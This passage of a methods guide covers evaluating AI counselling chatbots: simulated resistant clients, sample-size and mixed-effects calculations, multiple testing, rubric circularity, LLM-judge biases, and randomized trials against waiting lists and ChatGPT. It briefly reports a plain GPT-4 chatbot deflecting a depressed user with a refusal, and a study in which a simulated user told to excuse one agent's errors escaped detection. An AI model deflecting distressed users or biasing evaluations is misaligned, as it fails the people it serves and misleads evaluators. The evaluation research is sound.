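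Qin and colleagues write that clients cooperated with general-purpose models in more than 70% of turns, but the table gives resistance rates of 43% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 52% for MiniMax-M2.5. Clients meant to resist Gemini did so less often than its cooperative clients, so Gemini's two columns hardly test resistance. DeepSeek-v3.2 served as the client, the judge and one of the counsellors, and the simulator gave STREAMS the client's current emotion.

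These four models resemble a typical empathetic-prompt baseline. If such a baseline ties with a structured system on a judge's score, the developer should check how often each condition returned to the subject the client was avoiding.

### Resistance that changes from turn to turn

A client who resists at a fixed level gives the counsellor no reward for a good reply. *ODRA* instead tracks resistance as a number between 0 (fully cooperative) and 1 (highly resistant), and updates it after each of the therapist's messages:

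rₜ₊₁ = rₜ + Δ − 0.15 × (rₜ − r₀)

Here *r₀* is the client's usual level of resistance. The client model sets the shift *Δ* according to how helpful the last message seemed, from −0.10 for a very helpful one to +0.15 for a bad one. The limits are uneven because people tend to react more strongly to bad experiences than to good ones. The last term pulls resistance back towards *r₀*.

A client with a negative attitude starts with a resistance of 0.83. One very helpful reply lowers it to 0.73, and a second lowers it to 0.73 − 0.10 + 0.015 = 0.645. If the therapist then lectures the client, resistance rises to 0.645 + 0.15 + 0.028 = 0.823, almost back to the start. It would take nine very helpful replies in a row to bring this client's resistance below 0.33, where *ODRA* begins to treat the attitude as positive.

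The client model's prompt gives it different instructions depending on whether the number is below 0.33, between 0.33 and 0.66, or above 0.66. An LLM judge gave the clients 1.96 out of 2 for matching their intended resistance, compared with 1.18 without this mechanism.

Resistance also lowered the therapist's scores. On a scale from 0 to 6, focus on key thoughts and behaviours fell from 5.50 to 4.20, and guided discovery fell from 5.32 to 4.23. These drops are larger than most of the differences that ablations report, so two conditions are comparable only if their clients are equally difficult. The limits and the pull of 0.15 came from tuning, not from measurements of patients, so a developer who borrows the formula should try other values and check whether the conclusion still holds.

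### Setting up the runs

Every condition should use the same client profiles, starting messages and client instructions. The profiles should cover the people the system is meant for and include several levels of resistance. The client's prompt must not reveal which condition the client is talking to.

The client model should come from a different family than the counsellor and the judge, and part of the study should be repeated with a second client model. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that a customer-service agent's success rate rose from 67.0% to 75.9% when the simulated user changed from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5. A uniform rise would not harm an ablation, but the client model can also change how the systems rank. *ODRA* fine-tuned the same small model on several datasets and tested each version with cooperative clients. On guided discovery,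 the version trained on the MIRROR dataset scored 0.85 points higher than the one trained on MAGNeT's dialogues when DeepSeek played the client, but 0.18 points lower when GPT did.

Existing checks may not catch a simulated client that favours one system. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into simulated users working with AI agents on apps and documents. Three published sets of checks caught six, five and six of the faults. None caught a user instructed to excuse one agent's errors and praise its work. The researchers' own new set of checks caught all ten faults.

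Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and an update halfway through the runs could look like the effect of a component. The developer should use dated versions, record all settings, and alternate between conditions instead of finishing one before starting the next.

A useful way to test the analysis beforehand is to run one condition twice and compare the two runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test, using two samples from the same model. Any difference between the runs must be noise, so an analysis that often finds a significant difference is faulty.

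Before the final runs, the developer should write down the hypothesis, the main measure, the smallest difference that matters, the number of profiles and the analysis. The plan should also cover sessions that loop or end early. If resistant clients leave sessions with the baseline more often, dropping unfinished sessions would remove the baseline's worst results and make it look better.

### A model for paired sessions

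Some clients are harder to help than others in every condition. A mixed-effects model separates this from the effect of the condition:

yᵢⱼ = μⱼ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

The score *y* for profile *i* in condition *j* is the sum of the condition's average *μ*, the profile's effect *u*, and a remainder *e*. Statisticians call *u* a random intercept because it shifts all of a profile's scores by the same amount and the model treats the profiles as a sample from a larger population of clients.

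Tahir used this model for the experiment on reasoning and ACT, in which all six versions were tested on the same patients. The variance between patient profiles was 6.02, and the residual variance was 32.6 (a standard deviation of 5.71). Profiles therefore accounted for 6.02 / (6.02 + 32.6), or 16%, of the variation that remained after allowing for the version. Subtracting one version's score from another's for the same patient removes that 16%.

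Pairing gives only a modest gain here because most of the variation came from sources that pairing doesn't remove. Some of it is chance variation between runs, and some may come from particular patients suiting particular versions. Tahir's data can't separate the two because there is only one session per patient and version, which is a good reason to run each profile several times. *Beyond Compliance*, for example, generated three sessions for each of 100 profiles.

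Running the same client profile several times does not add clients to the sample. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small. The simplest remedy is to average the runs for each profile and condition before the analysis. The alternative is to add a term to the statistical model that lets the effect of condition vary by profile, which a random intercept alone doesn't do.

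### How many profiles or people

For two conditions that meet the same profiles once each, the number of profiles needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *σ* is the residual standard deviation, and *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The factor of 2 is needed because both scores in each pair contain noise.

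With Tahir's residual standard deviation of about 5.7, detecting a 2.5-point difference in fidelity requires 7.84 × 2 × 32.5 / 6.25, or about 82 profiles. Detecting a 1-point difference requires about 510. Halving the difference quadruples the number of profiles required. The earlier example of 0.3 points on a 5-point scale would require about 112 profiles if the residual standard deviation were 0.8.

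An interaction combines four scores, so detecting one takes twice as many profiles as detecting a difference of the same size between two scores, or about 163 for an interaction of 2.5 points. Tahir's study had 150 profiles, but an 80% chance of detecting its estimated interaction of 2.06 points would have required about 240.

Adding runs per profile helps less than adding profiles. Suppose that 20 of the residual variance of 32.5 is chance variation between runs, and the other 12.5 comes from profiles that suit one condition better than another. With three runs per profile, the variance of a profile's average is 12.5 + 20/3 = 19.2. Detecting a 2.5-point difference then takes 49 profiles instead of 82, but 147 sessions per condition instead of 82. The extra sessions are worthwhile if clinicians have to write each profile by hand, but not if new profiles are easy to produce.

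These numbers are based on a single fixed judge. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that disagreement between judges adds error that adding test items cannot remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that, in two applications, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for factors such as the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt.

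When each person uses only one version of a system, the usual rule is that a study needs about 16/*d*² people per group to reliably detect a difference of *d* standard deviations. The 16 is 2 × 2.8², rounded up. With 22 people per group, as in the 66-person trial of the staged chatbot, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 178 people per group.

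### Many tests and apparent ties

When an ablation compares several systems on many measures, some differences can look significant by chance. *DMT-CBT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared its CBT system with five others on nine measures, which makes 45 tests, and reported 31 differences as significant at the 5% level. If the systems were all equally good, about two of the 45 tests would be significant by chance. Chance therefore can't explain the overall pattern, but it could explain a few of the significant results. The direction of the differences also matters, because three of the 31 went against the new system, which scored lower than three of the others on the bond with the client.

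Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. Suppose three comparisons have p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040. The smallest must be below 0.05/3, or 0.017, and it is. The next must be below 0.05/2, or 0.025, and it isn't, so the procedure stops with one significant result. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient, limiting the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It would declare all three significant. Holm suits the few comparisons used to decide whether to keep a component, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a wider search for effects to follow up. *evalci* applies either one to every comparison, not just the reported ones.

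Subgroup analyses add still more tests. In Tahir's preference-trained model, reasoning changed fidelity by 0.08 points overall but lowered it by 5.05 among grieving patients. Tahir examined many subgroups and calls these results exploratory, so a developer should test that one prediction on new grieving profiles before turning reasoning off for grief.

The overall difference of 0.08 points is not significant, but that doesn't show the two conditions are equal. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.2 to 1.4, so reasoning might have lowered or raised the model's score by a point. To show that two conditions are practically equal, a developer needs an equivalence test, with a margin chosen before the runs. The data must rule out any loss or gain larger than that margin, which in practice means that the 90% confidence interval must lie entirely within it.

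For Tahir's comparison, the 90% interval is about −1.0 to 1.2. If the smallest difference that matters is 2.5 points, the two versions are equivalent and the developer can leave out the reasoning. If it is 1 point, the result is inconclusive, and settling the question would take about 557 profiles, assuming the true difference is zero.

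## Scoring the conversations

The choice of scale can decide which condition wins, and so can the choice of rater. Most of the scales that developers use come from research on human therapists:

| Instrument | Who normally fills it in | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale | Trained observers of CBT sessions | General skills, such as collaboration, and CBT skills, such as guided discovery |
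| ACT Fidelity Measure | Observers who know ACT | Behaviour that fits ACT and behaviour that goes against it |
| Therapist Empathy Scale | Observers of recorded sessions | Warmth, attunement and understanding, whatever the therapy |
| Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) | Trained coders | Partnership, empathy and responses to the client's talk about change, plus counts of questions and reflections |
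| Working Alliance Inventory | The client or the counsellor | Agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and the bond |

### How a scale can pick the winner

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale has 11 items worth up to 6 points each. Three of them cover setting an agenda, applying CBT techniques and assigning homework. Suppose an empathetic-prompt baseline scores 0 on those three, a CBT system scores 4 on each, and the two tie on the other eight. The CBT system wins by 12 points out of 66, but this shows only that it followed its prompt.

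The same system might do badly on the ACT Fidelity Measure, which counts it against the therapist to encourage a client to replace negative thoughts with positive ones. The Therapist Empathy Scale doesn't require any technique, but it favors the baseline, whose main instruction is to be empathetic. It also rates the expressiveness of the therapist's voice, which doesn't apply to a text conversation.

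PsychAgent, the counselling agent that Yang and colleagues compared with TheraMind and several general-purpose models, is a real example. An LLM judge scored each system's counselling on measures shared by all therapies and on measures specific to each therapy:

| System | Shared measures | Therapy-specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.54 | 7.41 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.88 | 7.74 |
| TheraMind | 6.25 | 6.94 |
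| PsychAgent | 7.32 | 7.91 |

TheraMind scores higher than both general-purpose models on the shared measures but lower than both on the therapy-specific ones. PsychAgent leads Qwen3-Max by 1.44 points on one set of measures and 0.17 on the other. The label "therapy-specific" also needs checking, because one of the measures used for behavioural therapy, the MITI, was designed for motivational interviewing.

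A developer should therefore use at least three measures. The first should cover the targeted method, such as the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale for a CBT system. It shows whether the component changed the counselling as intended, but not whether the change was an improvement.

The second measure should be neutral between methods, and it should be the main one for most claims that a system is "better". Yang and colleagues' form for human raters is a reasonable template. It covers ethics, the flow of the conversation, whether the help suits the client's problem, and whether the counsellor understands the client's feelings. A developer could add an item on whether the counsellor returns to subjects the client avoids, since general-purpose models can score well by avoiding them too.

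The third should capture the client's view. The short Working Alliance Inventory has 12 items, four each on goals, tasks and the bond, with nearly identical versions for clients and counsellors. In *CARE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to study 793 text-based sessions with 82 real clients. The counsellors' ratings correlated with their clients' at only 0.22 to 0.30. GPT-4o's ratings, based on the transcripts, correlated with the clients' at 0.37 to 0.48, and those from a small model that the researchers fine-tuned on client ratings did so at 0.46 to 0.52.

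Even a correlation of 0.5 leaves three-quarters of the variation in clients' ratings unexplained. In one session, the fine-tuned model inferred high respect from the client's polite words, although the client had arrived late and left early. If real clients take part, the developer should ask them to fill in the questionnaire themselves. A simulated client can fill it in too, but the developer should report its answers as another LLM's ratings.

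### When the system has already seen the rubric

Scoring is circular when the system was built with the same criteria used to score it. The prompt may repeat the rubric's wording, the developer may have used the rubric to select training data, or the same model may write and score the replies.

PsychAgent's training included a step of this kind. The system produced eight versions of each session, an LLM judge scored them, and the system learned from the best one. Both this scoring and the final test followed the *PsychEval* benchmark. Without the step, PsychAgent's therapy-specific score fell from 7.91 to 7.67, just below Qwen3-Max's 7.74, so its narrow lead on those measures may come from training with the test's scoring criteria. Its score on the shared measures fell only from 7.32 to 7.05, still well above Qwen3-Max's 5.88. However, PsychAgent had also been fine-tuned on the benchmark's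 conversations.

The human ratings are better evidence because the raters used a different rubric. Two graduate students rated PsychAgent, TheraMind and Qwen3-Max. They gave PsychAgent 4.30 and 4.37 out of 5, about 0.35 points more than each gave Qwen3-Max.

To test for circularity, someone outside the development team can choose a second rubric and keep it secret until the system is finished. Suppose the structured condition leads by 0.60 standard deviations on the familiar rubric and 0.15 on the new one. Losing three-quarters of the lead suggests that development improved the system's score on the familiar rubric more than it improved the skill. The lead could also shrink because the new rubric measures a different skill, or measures the same skill less reliably. To check this, the developer can have clinicians score conversations from other systems on both rubrics. If the two sets of scores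 agree closely, circularity is the likelier explanation.

Another test is to add details that the rubric rewards to the baseline prompt. Du and colleagues, whose rubric rewards bodily metaphors, could ask their baseline for them. If the baseline's score then matches their system's, the original gap is weak evidence of better therapy.

### Separate scores that measure the same thing

A rater who likes a counsellor's warmth may also give the counsellor high marks for technique, which psychologists call the halo effect. A developer may therefore present gains in empathy and fidelity as two findings when there is only one.

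In Tahir's ACT experiment, the judge's empathy and fidelity scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.87. No scale is perfectly reliable, so even two scales that measure exactly the same thing correlate at less than 1. If both had a reliability of 0.9, for example, their highest expected correlation would be 0.9. Tahir's two scores may therefore contain little more information than either one alone.

The correlation may also be partly real, because a capable model can be both warm and skilled. To check, the developer can write test conversations in which the counsellor shows only one of the two qualities. One counsellor might offer the client who feels like a burden only affectionate reassurance, while another might examine the evidence for that thought competently but coldly. If the judge gives the first counsellor a good CBT score, it is counting warmth as CBT skill.

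Scoring each scale in a separate call also helps, since the judge can't copy one score to the next. Separate ratings can reveal real differences. *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* had two experts with psychiatric training rate replies from nine models, and found a gap between the models' cognitive support and emotional resonance.

### How much one expert's rating is worth

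In the Japanese study by Kiuchi and colleagues, 15 counselling experts rated simulated sessions, and a single expert's ratings were unreliable. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between conversations rather than from differences between raters or chance. For one expert, it was 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the five scales and 0.03 on the fifth.

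Averaging several experts helps. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* similar raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If *r* is 0.25, the reliability of the average score is 0.40 with two raters, 0.75 with nine and 0.80 with twelve. A paper that relies on two clinicians may therefore have quite noisy scores for individual conversations, even if both are excellent therapists.

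The fifth scale would need about 129 raters to reach 0.80, so adding raters isn't a practical fix. It measured "softening sustain talk", or how well the counsellor avoids strengthening a client's arguments against change. The simulated clients rarely made such arguments, so the experts had little to rate. Giving the experts a "not observed" option would be better than making them guess.

The experts also had no joint training on how to apply the scales. Training might have raised agreement, but not necessarily by much. Kiuchi and colleagues cite research in which coders trained for about 40 hours and still reached only fair agreement on some parts of the MITI.

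### Tone, structure and length

Four LLM judges scored the same Japanese sessions. These are the average overall ratings out of 5, with six sessions in each condition:

| Rater | GPT-4-turbo, plain prompt | GPT-4-turbo, structured prompt | Claude 3 Opus, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 3.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
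| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 4.36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 4.53 |

Three of the four LLM judges reversed the experts' preference and rated GPT-4-turbo higher with the plain prompt. A developer who used only GPT-5.5 as the judge would have concluded that the structure made the counselling worse.

In their written reasons, the judges often praised a respectful tone, coherent structure and quick planning, whereas the experts complained about directive advice and shallow reflection of feelings. In one of the plain sessions, the counsellor kept sending encouragement, including "I'm cheering for you wholeheartedly!", even though the client had already said goodbye in several ways.

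The rubric probably contributed to the reversal. Its criteria for the LLM judges' overall score were acceptance, empathy, openness and belief in the client's strengths, all of which a chatbot can show just by being encouraging. The experts' overall item summarised counselling quality, so the two groups may have answered different questions. On the separate empathy and partnership scales, all four LLM judges agreed with the experts that the structured prompt was better.

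Consistent judges were not necessarily accurate. When the judges rescored the same transcripts, the reliability of a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the judge and the scale. On the overall scale, GPT-5.5 had a reliability of 0.72, but its scores averaged 1.53 points higher than the experts'.

All four LLM judges preferred Claude's structured sessions to GPT-4-turbo's, while the experts saw almost no difference. LLM judges may favour models from their own family, but that can't explain this result, because GPT-5.5 rated Claude's sessions 0.55 points above those of GPT-4-turbo, a model from its own family. In the published examples, Claude's replies are much longer and contain more encouragement. Choosing a judge from another family is still sensible, but it won't remove a preference that all the judges share.

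*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) makes the same point about averaging several judges. LLM judges from three companies rated ordinary chatbot replies, as did 151 people. The LLM judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people, who seem to have distinguished more between length and unnecessary text. But the LLM judges' ratings of responsiveness had almost no relationship with length. A developer therefore needs to measure how length affects each scale separately.

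Human raters may prefer longer replies too. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists compared therapists' answers from a public forum with answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama. Both groups generally rated the LLM answers higher for clarity, support and respect, and liked them more overall.

The LLM answers were also more positive in tone and much longer. The reported effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen ChatGPT answer would be longer than a randomly chosen therapist's answer about 98% of the time, and a Gemini answer about 83% of the time. The analysis did not adjust for length, so it can't show how much of the preference came from the extra text. Liking an answer did not mean endorsing its source, since 70% of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend an LLM for the kind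 of advice given in therapy.

### A judge that agrees with people on average

Yang and colleagues compared an LLM judge, Gemini-3, with their two graduate students on 522 conversations. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. Kappa was 0.675 between the two students, 0.770 between Gemini-3 and the first student, and 0.877 between Gemini-3 and the second. Gemini-3 also ranked the three systems in the same order as both students did.

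This is encouraging, but a judge that agrees with two people more than they agree with each other isn't necessarily more accurate than they are. The students were least consistent on how well the counsellor perceived the client's feelings (0.546) and most consistent on the quality of the help (0.747). Each rater also gave a 4 or 5 about 80% of the time, even though the instructions made 3 the default and reserved 5 for exceptional cases.

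Gemini-3's average score was just 0.02 points below the first student's, but the two differed more on individual systems. Gemini-3 rated Qwen3-Max 0.10 points higher than the student did and TheraMind 0.17 points lower. As a result, Qwen3-Max led TheraMind by 0.47 points in Gemini-3's scores, compared with 0.20 in the first student's and 0.38 in the second's. An ablation depends on such gaps, so a judge's average error matters much less than whether the error differs between conditions.

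### A scoring procedure

1. Remove reasoning text, tool calls and system names from every transcript, along with formatting such as bold type and bullet points. If clients will see the formatting, score a formatted copy separately.

2. Give every transcript a new random code. Kiuchi and colleagues hid the names of the conditions but called them Moon, Star and Sun for every client. Five of the experts rated all six clients, so they had a chance to learn what to expect from "Star".

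3. Ask raters to score each scale separately and quote a passage that supports each score. Yang and colleagues required such a passage, which makes it easier to see why two raters disagree.

4. If raters choose between two replies, show each pair to the LLM judge in both orders. Suppose it picks the structured reply in 70 of 100 pairs when that reply comes first and in 50 when it comes second. The fair estimate is 60%, and a study that used only the first order would have reported 70%.

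5. Once the scoring is finished, ask the human raters to guess the condition. In the study by Wang and colleagues, participants correctly identified who wrote both answers to a question about 45% to 60% of the time, compared with 16% for random guessing. Removing labels can't hide a distinctive style. If raters often guess correctly, compare the results from those who did and those who didn't.

6. Report the difference between conditions both with and without an adjustment for length. Suppose the structured condition leads by 0.40 points and its replies are 60 words longer. If an extra 100 words go with 0.3 more points within each condition, length accounts for about 0.18 of the lead.

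7. Report agreement for each scale, along with how often raters used each score. A single figure for the whole study can hide a scale on which nobody agreed.

8. Compare the LLM judge with clinicians separately in each condition.

For the last step, the developer takes a random sample of transcripts from each condition and has several clinicians rate them. The judge's error in the comparison is

error = (Jₛ − J_b) − (Cₛ − C_b)

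Here *J* is the judge's average score and *C* is the clinicians' average score, for the structured condition *s* and the baseline *b*. In the Japanese study, GPT-5.5's error on the overall scale was (4.14 − 4.61) − (3.22 − 2.39) = −1.30.

This check needs a reasonable number of transcripts. If the difference between the judge's and clinicians' scores has a standard deviation of 0.7 across transcripts, 50 transcripts per condition would estimate the error with a margin of about ±0.27, nearly as large as the 0.3-point improvement in the earlier example claim. With 200 per condition, the margin is about ±0.14.

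*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* compares LLM judges with three clinical experts who scored replies to the same 1,000 conversations. If an LLM judge's error is large, the developer should either rely on the clinicians' scores or subtract the estimated error from the judge's result and report the uncertainty in that estimate.

### When experts disagree about the right reply

Low agreement between experts doesn't necessarily undermine a comparison. Some experts are stricter than others, which lowers the ICC but cancels out when each expert rates both conditions. Although individual ratings in the Japanese study were unreliable, comparing each expert's own ratings for the same client showed a clear preference for the structured prompt, which scored 0.80 points higher overall (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.16).

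Experts sometimes disagree about what good counselling is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses. Their ICC was between 0.087 and 0.295, despite an extensive session to align their scoring. The study attributes the low agreement to principled disagreement about how an AI should respond and concludes that better calibration could not resolve it.

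That is plausible, but each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study can't show how consistently each of them would apply their own principles. A developer can check this by having experts rate some transcripts again a few weeks later. If the experts agree with their own earlier ratings but not with each other, they probably hold different views. If they don't agree with their own earlier ratings either, the scale needs clearer instructions or the study needs more raters. Differing views or inconsistent rating could explain the low agreement among Sinha and colleagues' reviewers.

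If the clinicians' views really differ, the average can mislead. Suppose eight clinicians rate two replies to "I'm a burden on other people". Four CBT therapists give 5 to the reply that asks about the evidence and 3 to the one that reflects the feeling, while four person-centred therapists do the opposite. Both replies average 4, but none of the clinicians considers them equal. The developer should report the two groups separately and conclude that each prefers a different reply. Adding more clinicians would change the averages only if it changed the proportion of each group.

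Experts who disagree about the best reply may still agree on which replies are unacceptable, so it's worth asking them separately whether each reply would be safe to send. If one clinician notices that the counsellor missed a sign of suicide risk, someone should review the conversation, even if the other seven gave it high marks.

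## Measuring effects on people and risks of harm

A clinician who rates one conversation above another is implicitly predicting that it would help the client more. The prediction can be wrong in several ways. A client might get an excellent question about the thought "I'm a burden on other people", close the app and never think about it again. Another might learn to question such thoughts but remain just as depressed, as in Sakata and colleagues' trial. A third might feel better mainly because the chatbot gave them a reason to spend ten minutes a day on their problems, which a plainer chatbot would also have done.

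Developers therefore need to measure symptoms weeks later, in people whom they randomly assigned to different systems. What the trial can show depends on the comparison group. Let *S* be the average improvement with a structured chatbot, *B* the improvement with an empathetic-prompt chatbot, and *W* the improvement on a waiting list. Then

S − W = (B − W) + (S − B)

The first term on the right is the benefit of having any decent chatbot to talk to, including the effect of expecting help. The second is what the therapeutic structure adds. A trial whose only control is a waiting list measures the sum of the two. To measure *S* − *B*, researchers need a second chatbot with the same model, app and reminders but without the therapeutic structure. It serves the same purpose as an attention placebo in trials of human therapy.

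### Therabot and the waiting list

The best-known trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot compared it with a waiting list, not with another chatbot. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to either Therabot or the waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the Therabot group after both four and eight weeks.

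Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), reports average reductions within the Therabot group of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. People often join a trial when they feel particularly bad and would have improved somewhat anyway, so the chatbot's effect is the difference between the Therabot group's improvement and that of the waiting-list group.

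In the same announcement, the senior researcher compares the results with those of gold-standard cognitive therapy. Nobody in the trial received cognitive therapy, so that comparison relies on other studies with other patients. Users spent about six hours with Therabot and reported an alliance with it similar to the one outpatients report with human therapists. The trial can't show how much of this a general chatbot with an empathetic prompt would have achieved. Heinz and colleagues call for future research with an active control.

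Pooled results put an upper bound on how much structure could add to a plain chatbot's effect. The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* found that CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations compared with control groups (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). For anxiety, the difference was 0.03, with an interval that included zero. Huang (2026) reviewed chatbots for depression and found no significant overall effect. If *S* − *W* is about 0.40 and a plain chatbot does at least some good, then *S* − *B* must be smaller than 0.40.

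Comparing a chatbot with human treatment doesn't isolate the effect of structured therapeutic reasoning either. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial in which distressed students had less anxiety after 12 weeks with an AI platform than after face-to-face group therapy. This result is useful to a university deciding what to offer, but the third group was on a waiting list and no group used a simpler chatbot, so the students might have done as well with one.

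### A solution-focused chatbot against ChatGPT

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) came much closer to testing the value of structure. The trial assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, an app that delivers solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT, or to no intervention. ChatMind first identifies the person's problem and expectations, then guides them towards a solution or a small step. People in the ChatGPT group used the ordinary app, which ran mostly on GPT-4o, and were told to talk about whatever was bothering them as if to an AI therapist. Both app groups were supposed to have nine conversations over three weeks.

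The effects are in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms, except for well-being, where positive numbers are better:

| Measure | ChatMind against no intervention | ChatGPT against no intervention | ChatMind against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −0.47 (−0.84 to −0.11) | −0.44 (−0.82 to −0.06) | −0.03 (−0.46 to 0.39) |
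| Depression severity and impairment | −0.25 (−0.66 to 0.15) | −0.12 (−0.50 to 0.26) | −0.13 (−0.51 to 0.25) |
| Anxiety | −0.37 (−0.83 to 0.08) | −0.27 (−0.70 to 0.16) | −0.11 (−0.54 to 0.32) |
| Well-being | 0.12 (−0.26 to 0.51) | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.56) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

Both chatbots reduced depression on the PHQ-9 by nearly the same amount compared with no intervention. A waiting-list trial of ChatMind alone would have shown the same effect (−0.47), and its developer could have attributed it to solution-focused therapy.

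The tie between ChatMind and ChatGPT is much less certain than their similar results make it look. The interval for the direct comparison runs from −0.46 to 0.39, so ChatMind's true advantage could be almost as large as its measured benefit over no intervention, or ChatGPT could be better by as much as 0.39. Kuta described the trial as a pilot and planned the sample to detect a difference of 1.24 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological treatment.

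The chatbots differed by 0.19 PHQ-9 points, with an interval from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's. This interval excludes a difference of 3.3 points, which Kuta cites as the smallest change that matters clinically. But neither chatbot's advantage over no intervention reached 3.3 points, so that is a demanding threshold for the difference between them.

Only 92 of the 147 people completed the final questionnaire, and they all knew which group they were in. Kuta also counted sessions differently in the two groups, tracking ChatMind sessions through the app but asking ChatGPT users to confirm each week that they had done theirs. By these counts, 17 of 44 people completed every ChatMind session and 38 of 60 completed every ChatGPT conversation. The gap may be real, since ChatMind was more rigid and required a promotional code, but self-reports could also have inflated the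 ChatGPT figure. Among the people who followed the protocol, ChatGPT users did slightly better on both depression measures, though again not significantly.

The participants weren't receiving psychiatric treatment, and the researchers recruited some of them through a well-being app owned by ChatMind's parent company. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people with severe depression.

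The two systems were also complete products, and ChatMind differed from the default ChatGPT baseline in its interface and session format as well as its therapy. A developer could isolate the effect of the therapy by putting a general supportive prompt inside the ChatMind app and randomly assigning people to that version or the original.

That trial would need to be large. Suppose the developer wants to show that the two versions are equivalent to within 0.24 standard deviations, the smallest difference that Watkins and Newbold think matters to depressed patients. If the versions are equal, the developer would need about 300 people per group finishing the trial to have an 80% chance of showing it. With Kuta's completion rate of 63%, that means recruiting about 475 per group. Adjusting for each person's starting score would reduce the 300 to about 190 if starting and final scores correlate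 at 0.6.

Three weeks is also a short time. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a review that found no substantial effects of chatbots on depression or anxiety at a three-month follow-up. A structured therapy might teach skills that last after the effects of a supportive conversation have worn off, so the developer should measure symptoms again a few months later.

### An empathetic prompt against plain GPT-4

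In *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 without a counselling prompt to GPT-4 with an empathetic one, a comparison most developers skip. They assigned 60 Afghan women to plain GPT-4, GPT-4 as a "supportive listener", or a waiting list. The supportive listener's prompt asked for attentive, non-judgemental listening in simple English, without pushy questions or requests to recall trauma, and did not name any therapy. Each woman in the two chatbot groups had a single conversation of about an hour with her chatbot.

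The researchers measured anxiety and depression on a 42-point scale before the chat and a week after it:

| Group (20 women each) | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive listener | 19.65 | 17.05 | −2.60 |
| Plain GPT-4 | 17.35 | 20.50 | +3.15 |
| Waiting list | 18.55 | 20.20 | +1.65 |

The changes in the two chatbot groups differ by 5.75 points, or 1.1 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 9 points. Some of that gap probably reflects the starting scores, because the supportive listener group began 2.30 points worse than the plain group, and unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average. Comparing only the final scores gives a gap of 3.45 points, and an analysis that adjusted for starting scores would probably give a figure between the two.

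Sahab and colleagues report that symptoms increased significantly with plain GPT-4, but the waiting-list group also got worse. The difference between the two groups was 1.50 points, with an interval from about −2 to 5, so the trial can't show whether plain GPT-4 was harmful, harmless or slightly helpful.

The plain chatbot was also a weak baseline. When a woman said she felt depressed, it might reply that it was "unable to provide the help that you need" and suggest a professional or someone she trusted. The supportive listener also recommended professional help but offered to keep talking. Neither chatbot retained earlier messages in the conversation, unlike almost all systems in use now. An effect this large is unlikely to recur with a current model that is considerate by default.

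Even so, the result is a reason for caution when comparing a structured system with an unprompted model. Structured prompts nearly always include an instruction to be kind, and in this trial a prompt with no therapy method produced a large difference in symptoms.

Other trials with two chatbots measured participants' experience instead of symptoms. In their trial of the staged chatbot, Elahimanesh and colleagues asked participants about sadness and anxiety at the start to check that the groups were similar, but they state that the study does not address therapeutic efficacy.

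### Limbic's cognitive layer

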